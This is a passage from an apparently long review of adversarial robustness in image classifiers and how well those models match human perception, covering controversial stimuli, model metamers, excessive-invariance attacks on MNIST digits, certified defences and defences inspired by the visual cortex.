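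| Capsule network with redrawing | 0.29% | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Kernel density | 3.21% | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 1.00% | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |

The analysis-by-synthesis model predicted people's ratings best overall, but with a correlation of 0.699, it explained only about half the variation in a typical person's ratings. Golan and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, which is how well any model could predict the ratings, in two ways. For a lower bound, they correlated each person's ratings with the average ratings of the other 29, since a correct model should predict people at least this well. For an upper bound, they used a computer to search for the single set of predictions with the highest possible average correlation with each person's ratings. All nine models fell significantly short of even the lower bound.

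On ordinary digits, however, all six discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the analysis-by-synthesis model did. That model classifies 99% of MNIST test digits correctly, so its lower correlation probably comes from how it spreads probability over the digits rather than from wrong answers. When Golan and colleagues simulated other mixtures of images, it predicted ratings best only if the vast majority were synthesised, as 88% were in the experiment. The original capsule network was the most accurate network on the test set but among the worst at predicting people's ratings of synthesised images.

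### The same test on small photographs

Digits are simple, and Golan and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting may be a special case because people produce it by moving their hands. They repeated the experiment with seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 synthesised images and 60 ordinary photographs. The synthesised images were different for each group, but the results were almost identical.

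The analysis-by-synthesis model reportedly does not work well on CIFAR-10, so a hybrid called the joint energy model took its place. Its training rewards both correct labels and a high estimated probability for images like those in the training set. It predicted people's responses best overall, with a correlation of 0.434. The two adversarially trained networks reached 0.387 and 0.373, and the other discriminative networks ranged from 0.268 to 0.302. Again, every model scored below the noise ceiling.

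These results only partly confirm the digit result. On the synthesised images alone, the hybrid's correlation (0.351) did not differ significantly from those of the adversarially trained networks (0.340 and 0.337). The kernel density model, which had done well on digits, misclassified 61% of ordinary photographs and predicted people's responses worst. On ordinary photographs, a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet predicted people's responses best.

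The instructions may also have affected the ratings by leading people to report objects they would not otherwise have noticed. In pilot runs, a few people rated every synthesised image as containing nothing. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each image contained hints of at least one object, asked them to give at least 25% to any category the image reminded them of, and promised a bonus for detecting difficult objects.

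### Do people recognise digits by generating them?

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include generative inference, as in the analysis-by-synthesis account. Some of the clearest support comes from the two versions of the capsule network, which share the same trained network but reach decisions differently. Comparing redrawn digits with the image raised the correlation on synthesised images from 0.439 to 0.566. The hybrid CIFAR-10 model scored 0.351 on synthesised images, compared with 0.162 for a purely discriminative network of the same design. However, the hybrid also adjusts its input in 20 steps before classifying it, which may account for part of the difference.

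Three further checks addressed other explanations for the analysis-by-synthesis model's lead:

- It has a separate network for each digit, so Golan and colleagues trained ten small VGG networks to detect one digit each. The combination still detected digits in meaningless images.
- People have seen much more than digits, so they trained simple digit classifiers on features from a network that had learned to recognise photographs. These did not match people better than the analysis-by-synthesis model.
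- Starting from noise might have favoured the model, so they repeated the synthesis from real 3s, 7s and 8s. People would still read most of the resulting images as the analysis-by-synthesis model did.

For these checks, the experimenters inspected the images themselves and collected no new ratings from participants. This is enough to spot a network that classifies static as a 7, but not to detect a modest improvement.

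A simpler explanation is that people report a digit only when the whole image looks like one. Generative models also require this, whereas a discriminative network needs only enough evidence to favour one label. The kernel density model's results support this explanation. The model compares pixels with stored examples and does not represent pens or strokes, yet it predicted people's ratings of synthesised digits better than every discriminative network. This suggests that the comparison with complete digits is what matters, and that the representation of a digit can be crude.

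Teaching the small VGG to reject non-digits raised its correlation on synthesised images only from 0.434 to 0.498. Adversarial training under an ℓ2 bound did more, producing a correlation of 0.565. This was about the same as the redrawing capsule network's, although the adversarially trained network has no generative component. A discriminative network can therefore become about as human-like on these images as some models that use reconstruction.

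The choice of models also affected the outcome, because a different set would have produced a different test. Fifteen of the 36 pairs consisted of two discriminative models, and these pairs supplied 300 of the 720 synthesised images. Most of those images looked meaningless to people, so any model that detected nothing in them had an advantage. Golan and colleagues concede that which model appears best will depend on the images until one model predicts human responses best on all of them.

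They also used only one trained copy of each network, so quirks of that copy may have lowered its score. The task also let people deliberate, because they rated ten digits per image and could go back to correct earlier ratings. Someone might compare a strange image with remembered digits when asked how likely each one is, but not when reading a clear digit at a glance.

People can also see characters in static, as Gosselin and Schyns's observers did, but the noise that prompted their reports resembled an S on average. In the synthesised images, a discriminative network detects a digit with high confidence, but people looking for digits find none.

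### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Disagreement between models exposes their errors but shows little about what information a network has discarded. To find out, experimenters can synthesise images, called model metamers, that look different but produce the same activity inside a network. The earlier linear classifier illustrates the idea because it has weights on only 40 pixels and ignores the other 744. It resists small attacks, but erasing the 3 completely leaves the score at 0, and the classifier still labels the blank image "3", which no person would do.

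In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to networks trained on photographs and speech. They recorded a network's activity A at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity, A′. The adjustment minimised ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, the size of the difference relative to the original activity. In a network that passes signals only forward, matching one layer also matches every later layer, so the network gives both images the same label.

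People then chose among 16 categories, as in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. They could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but recognition fell with depth in all ten standard networks and approached chance at the last layers. Many late-layer metamers looked like static. The networks were therefore invariant to changes that make an object unrecognisable to people, and a network can have such invariances even if it also has human-like invariance to position or noise.

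Training on images with textures taken from paintings, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training made them easier to recognise, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same benefit. This agrees with the human-like traces that ℓ2 adversarial training left in the synthesised digits. The late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

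More robust networks do not always have more human-like invariances. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and people's recognition of the metamers (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.10). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, one that smooths its signals before discarding pixels and one that begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The version with cortical filters was more robust than standard AlexNet and resisted attacks about as well as the smoothing version, but people recognised the smoothing version's metamers much more often.

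An adversarially robust network gives the same answer to images that people cannot tell apart, whereas a network has recognisable metamers if people give the same answer to images to which it responds identically. A network can have either property without the other, and the 40-pixel classifier's response to a blank image is one example.

The discarded information seems to vary between networks. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually could not recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-layer metamers made for several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, unlike those made for a single network. Matching several networks at once apparently removes some of their individual peculiarities.

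The search method also affects which equivalent images researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search and finds images that differ from the original much more than metamers do. When these images were generated from late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised them far more accurately than they recognised late-layer metamers. A network can therefore have both recognisable and unrecognisable invariances. But the observers in these comparisons were networks, and a network's ability to recognise an image is only indirect evidence that a person could.

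None of these metamer studies used handwritten digits. MNIST images have less texture to ignore than photographs, so digit networks might have fewer invariances that humans don't share. But discriminative networks detected digits in meaningless images, which suggests that digit networks have some of these invariances.

### Ambiguous digits and differences between people

Disagreement between people limits how well their answers can be predicted, and the noise ceiling measures that limit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the disagreement itself in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They synthesised digits near the boundaries where networks switch from one answer to another, expecting people to find these digits ambiguous too.

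One of Wei and colleagues' methods pushes a single classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7. The penalty is −½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7), which is 0.69 when each probability is 0.5 but 1.20 when one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. The other method pushes one classifier towards "3" and another towards "7", as in the earlier work. To keep the images looking like handwriting, they used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a digit by removing the noise in small steps. After each step, the program adjusts the image slightly to reduce the penalty.

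Wei and colleagues collected answers from 400 people but excluded 154 who failed checks, leaving 116,715 answers to 19,943 images in a collection called variMNIST. People disagreed on more than half of the images. On nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Wei and colleagues found it harder to make people disagree about digits than about photographs.

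The diffusion model may be much of the reason these images divide people. Any plausible handwritten shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 is likely to do so, even if the networks that guided it use very different features from those people use. Wei and colleagues note that images made without such a model are often hard to recognise.

Images also received fewer than six answers each on average. Wei and colleagues counted an image as balanced between its two target digits if each digit received at least 10% of the answers, so one dissenter among six was enough. That person may have answered by mistake or been undecided. People also often change their answers to noisy digits, so disagreement between people does not by itself show that they see the digits differently.

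Training networks on the answers provides better evidence of lasting differences. Training on the group's answers improved predictions of people's choices by about 20 percentage points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5 more. The individual training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, mainly on the images they disagreed about most. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits stayed almost the same on average, though one of the five network designs became significantly less accurate after training on the group's answers.

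Before this training on human answers, the uncertainty of one network, a version of VGG, was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a digit, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Afterwards the correlation was 0.74. The low starting figure may be partly due to selection, because every image was meant to be difficult for some network.

Wei and colleagues then recruited 18 people, trained a network on each person's answers, and synthesised about 180 new images for each of 18 pairs. Each image was meant to look like one digit to one member of the pair and a different digit to the other. Pairs gave the two intended digits, one each in either order, only about 3 percentage points more often than with the first round of images. When they did, each person gave the digit intended for them about 12 points more often than before. The networks had therefore learned something about how particular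 people read ambiguous digits, but not enough to control their answers reliably.

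## Small changes that turn one digit into another

Many of the late-layer metamers looked like static, so people had no correct answer to give. A classifier's mistake is clearer when someone changes one legible digit into another and the classifier's label stays the same. If someone fills in the 40 pixels that separate the 3 from the 8 in the earlier example, any reader will see an 8, but a classifier that has learned to ignore changes of this size may still label it a 3.

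Let f(x) be a classifier's answer to an image x, and O(x) the answer that people give. Suppose both are correct, and an attacker then changes x to x*, staying within a norm bound ε. Two errors are possible:

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), but O(x*) = O(x). The answer changes though the digit has not.
- Excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x). The answer stays though people now see another digit.

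*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) counts an image as a case of excessive invariance only if people see a digit in it, which excludes static. Most robustness tests look only for excessive sensitivity, so they treat any change of answer within the bound as a mistake. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a classifier that gives every image the same answer has no excessive sensitivity.

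### Changing the digit but not the output

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper, showed how much an image can change without affecting a trained network's output. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards because it keeps all the information in an image until its last step. It converts the image into a list of numbers, a few of which are the scores for the ten digits. The rest do not affect the answer. They combined the scores from one digit with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get an image. The image looked like the second digit, but its scores were exactly those of the first. The method also worked on photographs, and a search with the same aim produced nearly matching outputs in a network of standard design.

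"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' insensitivity to changes that turn one digit into another partly to the usual training objective, cross-entropy. This objective trains a network to get labels right, but not to use all the evidence for them. In one experiment, each MNIST digit had an extra pixel whose position gave away the label. A standard network made no errors on these images but misclassified 74% of digits once the pixel was removed. The reversible network misclassified 57%. A modified objective, which penalises a network for leaving information about the label in outputs it doesn't use for classification, reduced this to 35%.

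These changes had no size limit. Tramèr and colleagues observe that an attack without one is trivial, because an attacker who starts with an 8 can replace it with any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. They therefore looked for the smallest changes that would turn one digit into another.

### From an 8 to a 3 in about 25 pixels

One version of their attack limits the number of changed pixels (an ℓ0 bound). It starts with a test digit, such as an 8, and searches the training images for the nearest digit of another class. A program tries to align the two with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, and moderate changes of slant and size. None of these changes should affect which digit a person sees. For the 8, the search might find a 3 that lies almost on top of it.

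The program then marks every pixel where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range. Some of these differences separate an 8 from a 3, while others are quirks of handwriting. To tell them apart, the program groups the marked pixels into clusters and applies every combination of clusters to the 8. A generative network scores how plausible each result is as a 3, which helps the program leave out unnecessary changes and halves the number of altered pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals by an average of 25.9 pixels out of 784, or about 3%.

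The ℓ∞ version can change every pixel, but by at most ε. It aligns the original with a digit of a chosen class, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, and moves each pixel as far towards that digit as ε allows. At ε = 0.4, a new stroke on a blank background can reach a grey level of 0.4, and an old stroke can fade from 1 to 0.6. The old stroke is still darker than the new one, so it should be easier to change a digit by adding strokes than by removing them.

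Neither version uses the classifier under test, so the same images and human labels can serve for many classifiers. Forty people each labelled 100 digits. Half of the digits were unaltered, and these caused almost no disagreement. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a digit other than the original. The ℓ0 attack succeeded for 55% of images, and the ℓ∞ attack for 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound. Of the hand-made images, 26% succeeded at ε = 0.3 and 88% at ε = 0.4.

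The 55% may be too high for the 70% criterion. Tramèr and colleagues also report that 34 images kept their original label and 18 had no consensus, which with 55 changed images would total 107 out of 100. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues described what appears to be the same experiment. They reported 48 changed images in their text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in their table. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, they reported 14 in the text and 21% in the table. The higher figures may include images where the new digit was the most common answer but fell short of 70%.

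Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the images that had changed people's answers. All six agreed with people on 99% of clean digits. The table shows how often they agreed with people's new answers.

| Classifier | ℓ0 images | ℓ∞ images, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞ images, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against ℓ0 attacks | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
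| Adversarial training, ℓ2 bound of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white input | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network did best on all three sets. The analysis-by-synthesis model usually missed the change of digit in the ℓ∞ images, even though this type of model best predicted people's ratings of Golan and colleagues' synthesised digits. However, the column for ε = 0.3 covers only about 21 images, so 33% is about seven of them. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. The one that Jacobsen and colleagues tested in 2019 matched people's labels on only 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly less often than two of the defended classifiers did.

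A better controlled comparison used a single network design and varied only the bound in adversarial training. The larger the bound, the less often the network's labels matched people's. Tramèr and colleagues report that even robustness to changes smaller than 0.1 made networks more excessively invariant than undefended ones. This side effect also appeared at change sizes where the training gave little protection. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 classified only 6% of digits correctly under an ordinary attack at 0.3, and it was also worse than an undefended network at detecting when a change of 0.3 or more had produced a new digit.

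### A correct proof and a wrong answer

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against stronger attacks. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the bound can alter a classifier's answer. For the earlier linear classifier with weights on only 40 pixels, changing each pixel of a clean 3 by at most 0.4 raises its score from 0 to at most 40 × 0.4 = 16. This is below the threshold of 20, which proves that the answer will remain "3".

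But an attacker can use this allowance to draw all the missing strokes at a grey level of 0.4. Most people would probably see an 8 with a faint left side. The proof is still correct, but the classifier is wrong because its threshold is too high to detect strokes that a reader would notice. It uses only the strokes that distinguish the two digits, so using sensible features does not prevent excessive invariance.

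Tramèr and colleagues found the same conflict in a published defence. Its developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 images altered automatically within this bound, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on only 60% of these images according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

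People changed their answer for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, and a classifier that never changes its answer must disagree with them on those images. The certified classifier's scores are almost exactly what these rates predict. The hand-made images came from someone who was trying to change the digit, so the scores do not mean that the classifier would misread most digits in ordinary use. But the images are evidence about the worst case, which is what a certificate covers.

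### Why no single bound is right

For any digit, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. A classifier that resists only changes smaller than ε* may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit intact. But making it resist all changes up to some size above ε* would force it to mislabel at least one image that people read as another digit.

In the earlier example, the 8 is about 6.3 from the 3 in Euclidean distance, while the same 3 moved sideways is just under 11 away. With an ℓ2 bound of 6, the classifier may misread the moved 3. Raising the bound to 11 requires it to label the moved 3 correctly, but also to call the 8 a "3".

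A distance measure would remove this conflict if it placed any two images of the same digit closer together than either is to an image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure, one could store a single example of each digit and correctly label every new image by its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would provide such a measure, because the distance could be set to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two images with different labels.

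The proof concerns a measure that is right for every possible image, so an imperfect measure could still be much better than counting pixel differences. But a designer can't expect to find the ideal measure first and then use it to make classification easy.

Classifiers that are too insensitive to changes in an image can still do well on the MNIST test set because it contains few images that lie between two digits. Its digits are centred and almost black and white. Tramèr and colleagues argue that this lets classifiers rely on properties that predict the label in MNIST but not in handwriting generally. For example, the number of pixels darker than mid-grey should reveal little about whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

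Jacobsen and colleagues described an extreme case in 2019, a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of just under 0.5 rarely affect it. But adding strokes slightly lighter than mid-grey can turn a 1 into a legible 4. The conversion erases those strokes, so the classifier receives the same image as before.

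### What people see within the usual bounds

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested more directly whether images that are close under a norm look alike to people. Its 399 participants each labelled 25 images. One group saw original images, another saw images from ordinary adversarial attacks, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as a network. The changes to the images in the last two groups were the same or similar in size. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

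| Images and size of change | Originals | Ordinary attacks | Altered to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited 75 images of digits by hand, changing an average of about 35 pixels in each. For every edited image, most participants chose a digit other than the original, and they were nearly as confident about these images as about the originals. With the altered photographs, confidence fell from above 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, so many of those images had probably become hard to recognise, rather than looking like a different object.

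The altered images were meant to fool the network too, so the study does not measure excessive invariance. It does show that common bounds allow changes that turn one digit into another. Two images can also look alike when the distance between them is large, as the moved 3 shows. Sharif and colleagues add that attacks within these bounds may still be imperceptible in practice, because the attacker usually has no reason to change what people see.

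### Smaller bounds and more varied training

The simplest response is to use a smaller bound, such as 0.1, so that any new stroke is faint. Sharif and colleagues accept that a low enough bound might prevent attacks from misleading people, but it could also exclude attacks that fool only machines. They also consider setting a separate bound for each image. This makes sense for digits because some pairs are easier to turn into each other than others, as Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019. But nobody had an automatic way to set these bounds, so people might have to check every image.

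In photographs, even a small bound does not always keep an image true to its label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.03. Their best network classified 74% of the photographs correctly under attack. They estimated that people would score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth no longer fit their original labels. A network that agrees with people about such an image is marked wrong. The human study was small, and the images came from attacks on a network that was already robust.

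*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that attacks on a standard classifier exploit features with little connection to the correct label, which leaves people's answers unchanged, while attacks on a robust classifier have to change features closely tied to the label, which changes people's answers too. If this holds for real images, a perturbation bound that is safe for testing a standard classifier may be too large for testing a robust one.

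Another response is to vary the training images. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against attacks that slightly rotated or shifted a digit before changing its pixels. This made it harder for the networks to become robust to very large pixel changes, and they agreed with people more often. When the bound on pixel changes was large, they still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

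In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added altered digits to the training set. Ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.3 had raised their network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, but reduced its agreement with people on hand-made altered digits from 80% to 57.9%. They then asked ten people to label 500 automatically altered digits. Training on these digits and on ordinary attacks at the same time gave 79% accuracy under attack and 71% agreement with people.

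The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained their networks on altered digits labelled by the algorithm, agreement with people fell below 30%. Joint training is promising, but it did not match the undefended network's 80% agreement or the adversarially trained network's 88.9% accuracy under attack. The researchers tested only one network design, and its scores fluctuated during training.

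### Perceptual distances

Another option is to replace pixel differences with a measure of how different two images look. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a long-standing measure of image quality, is 1 for identical images and lower for less similar ones. SSIM has the same weaknesses as a norm. Sharif and colleagues found that two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while a picture and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77. A photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36.

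Newer measures compare the activity that two images produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested one called LPIPS against people's judgements of how visible various attacks were. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, and even an untrained network did better than Euclidean distance. This is good evidence that LPIPS predicts whether people notice a change, but a noticeable change, such as static on a 3, does not necessarily change the label.

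A distance measure that relies on a network may share the network's weaknesses. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse such a measure's ranking of which images are more alike, while people's judgement stays the same. An attacker could therefore target the measure as well as the classifier.

### Large visible changes to digits and photographs

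Researchers have recently looked for excessive invariance to changes well beyond small bounds. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a method that gradually changes one photograph until it looks almost identical to another, moving only in directions that barely affect the network's confidence. The network stays about equally confident in its original answer throughout, although people would see very different pictures at the start and end.

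*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image by at least a set amount while keeping the network's answer correct. Networks kept their original answers with almost complete confidence after changes with a Euclidean size of about 11 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training did not prevent this. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector based on the network's internal activity flagged all of them, but an attack adapted to that detector evaded it.

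It is less clear whether people can read these images. Borji mostly tested other networks in place of people, and the human pilot study had only five participants. On CIFAR-10, a second network's accuracy fell to 48.5%, but random noise of the same size lowered it further, to about 15%. On MNIST, a second network still gave the original label to at least 95% of the images in one comparison, so many of the digits may have remained legible. The CIFAR-10 images also turn into coloured noise instead of showing another object, so they would not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of excessive invariance.

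### Who decides what a classifier should ignore

Designers need human judgement to decide which changes a classifier should ignore, even if they are not trying to copy human vision. When they set a norm bound, they make this decision without checking it against what people see. At ε = 0.3, a common bound for adversarial training on MNIST, a person with an image editor could change what others read in about a quarter of the digits. Designers can check a bound by showing people images altered as far as it allows and including "no digit" among the possible answers. Some of these images should be deliberately altered by a person, because the automated attack at ε = 0.4 produced fewer than half as many changes of digit as the hand-made one.

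## Networks built on ideas from human vision and tested under attack

The most direct way to test whether human vision can make a classifier robust is to build one property of human vision into a classifier and then attack it. Researchers have tried a classifier that redraws each digit before classifying it, filters and noise modelled on the visual cortex, and several blurred views of one image, like those a moving eye provides.

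Papers on networks inspired by human vision usually report accuracy under attack. Better attacks can only lower this figure, so the first figure published for a defence is often its highest. The most reliable figures come from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

### A classifier that redraws the digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built the analysis-by-synthesis classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. This kind of model later predicted people's ratings best in Golan and colleagues' experiment. Each of the classifier's ten generative networks turns eight numbers, z, into a drawing G(z) of one digit. The numbers might capture properties such as slant or stroke width.

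To classify an image x, the program always compares it with complete digits. For each digit, it searches for the drawing that best matches x. It tries 8,000 random lists of numbers, keeps the best, and improves it in 50 small steps. The digit's score is −‖x − G(z)‖²/(2σ²), where G(z) is the drawing made from the list z and σ is a constant, minus a penalty if z is unusual for that digit. The program chooses the digit with the highest score.

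This design limits the effect of a small change to an image. Leaving aside the penalty, suppose an image of a 3 is at a Euclidean distance of 4 from the best drawing of a 3 and 7 from the best drawing of any other digit. A change of size ε can raise the first distance to at most 4 + ε and lower the second to no less than 7 − ε. The answer stays "3" as long as 4 + ε is less than 7 − ε, so an attacker needs a change of at least 1.5. With similar reasoning, Schott and colleagues calculated that the model resists changes up to an average size of 0.69 on MNIST, assuming that the search always finds the best drawing.

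Attackers normally follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error depends on each pixel. The gradient is hard to use here because the classifier finds its answer by search. Schott and colleagues therefore estimated gradients from small changes to the image, transferred attacks from other networks, and used attacks that need only the classifier's final answer. They also designed an adaptive attack that repeatedly blends the image 1% of the way towards the model's best drawing of another digit. The table shows how many digits each classifier still labelled correctly under the most effective attack for each image.

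| Classifier | No attack | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| The same design with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

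Analysis by synthesis was far more accurate than the others under the ℓ2 bound but got only 8% right under the ℓ∞ bound. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a Euclidean change of 0.3 × 28, or 8.4, much larger than the ℓ2 bound of 1.5. A classifier that relies on Euclidean distance has little protection against a change that size.

The adversarially trained network did best against ℓ∞ attacks, the type it had trained on, but an attacker could fool it on a typical digit by changing just four pixels. It led at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, but at 0.35 the version of analysis by synthesis with rounded pixels would have been well ahead.

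Successful attacks on the analysis-by-synthesis models often produced images that looked partway between two digits, which suggests that the models' errors were closer to the ones people make. But a model can also be too resistant to changes in an image. Fooling the version with rounded pixels took 36 changed pixels for a typical digit, while Tramèr and colleagues often needed to change only about 26 to make people see a different digit. These numbers are consistent with the earlier finding that this version misses many such changes.

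### Rounding pixels on MNIST

Much of the success under the ℓ∞ bound comes from rounding pixels, not from ideas about human vision. Two of the classifiers in the table first round every pixel to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5, as does the one Jacobsen and colleagues described. Rounding erases an attack of size 0.3 except at pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST images have few of these.

Rounding raised the accuracy of an ordinary network under this attack from 0% to 64%, without adding any human-like feature. A digit classifier therefore needs to beat this control to count as robust at ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained network beat it by 24 percentage points, and analysis by synthesis with rounding beat it by 13.

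Rounding can also help an attacker. Raising nine background pixels to the cut-off of 0.5 makes a Euclidean change of 0.5 × √9, or 1.5, just within the ℓ2 bound. The classifier then rounds these pixels up to full ink, doubling the size of the change. Under the ℓ2 bound, the network with rounding got 3% right, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. The typical attack that fooled the network with rounding had a size of 0.9, equivalent to raising about three background pixels to the cut-off.

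Comparing the two classifiers that use rounding shows more clearly what the drawings contribute. Analysis by synthesis was more accurate under all three bounds, and the difference was largest for changes to a few pixels (82% compared with 38%). Changing a few pixels does little to make one complete digit resemble another, so this result is some of the best evidence that a human-inspired design can improve robustness on digits.

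### The same idea on photographs

The classifier is slow because it compares each image with 80,000 random drawings, 8,000 for each digit, before improving the best ones. It also did not scale to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues reached only 54% accuracy even without an attack.

A better generative model solved the accuracy problem but not the robustness problem. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a model that learns to turn noise back into images. One network was trained on all ten categories, because training a separate network for each category left each with too few photographs. The classifier was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4% for a comparable discriminative network.

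The classifier got every attacked photograph wrong, both under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, and under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. The test covered only 216 photographs because one forward and backward pass through the model took about 90 minutes, but a score of 0% leaves little doubt that the classifier is vulnerable to these attacks.

The generative classifier was hardly more robust to other corruptions. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, it scored 76.2% and the discriminative network 74.4%. Without the noisy images, it scored 75.7%, below the discriminative network's 80.2%. It is trained to remove noise, so one would expect it to do better on noisy images.

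Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the photograph model may have failed because Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity between MNIST digits but not between photographs. Another possible reason is that the MNIST model can adjust only eight numbers to fit an image, whereas the photograph model can adjust as many numbers as the image contains and can presumably fit an attacker's changes too. Zimmermann and colleagues ruled out a third explanation, that the model rated a blend of two photographs as more probable than either original. Earlier generative models had this flaw, but the new model did not and still failed. Recognition by generating images may therefore need a compact description of the object to resist attacks, and such descriptions are much easier to learn for digits.

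### Filters and noise from the visual cortex

Neuroscientists know the early stages of vision in enough detail to simulate them in a network. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that networks with a layer resembling the primary visual cortex of monkeys tended to resist attacks. They built VOneNets, which replace the first layers of a convolutional network with a simulation of this area.

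The simulation begins with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a certain width and angle in a small part of the image. Their properties follow measurements from monkeys, and training does not change them. The next step imitates the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. The last step adds noise, because a real nerve cell responds differently each time it receives the same input. The variance of this noise grows with the unit's response. The rest of the network is conventional and learns from labelled photographs.

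On a benchmark that combines attacks with ordinary corruptions such as blur, VOneNets beat the networks they were based on by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. These figures therefore don't measure resistance to attack alone.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) examined how the noise helps and found that it makes the network's responses to clean and attacked images overlap. Suppose an attack shifts a unit's response by 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who saw only this response could tell whether the image was clean or attacked with just 54% accuracy, so later layers receive little sign of the attack. With a stronger attack that shifted the response by 3.2, the accuracy would be about 95%.

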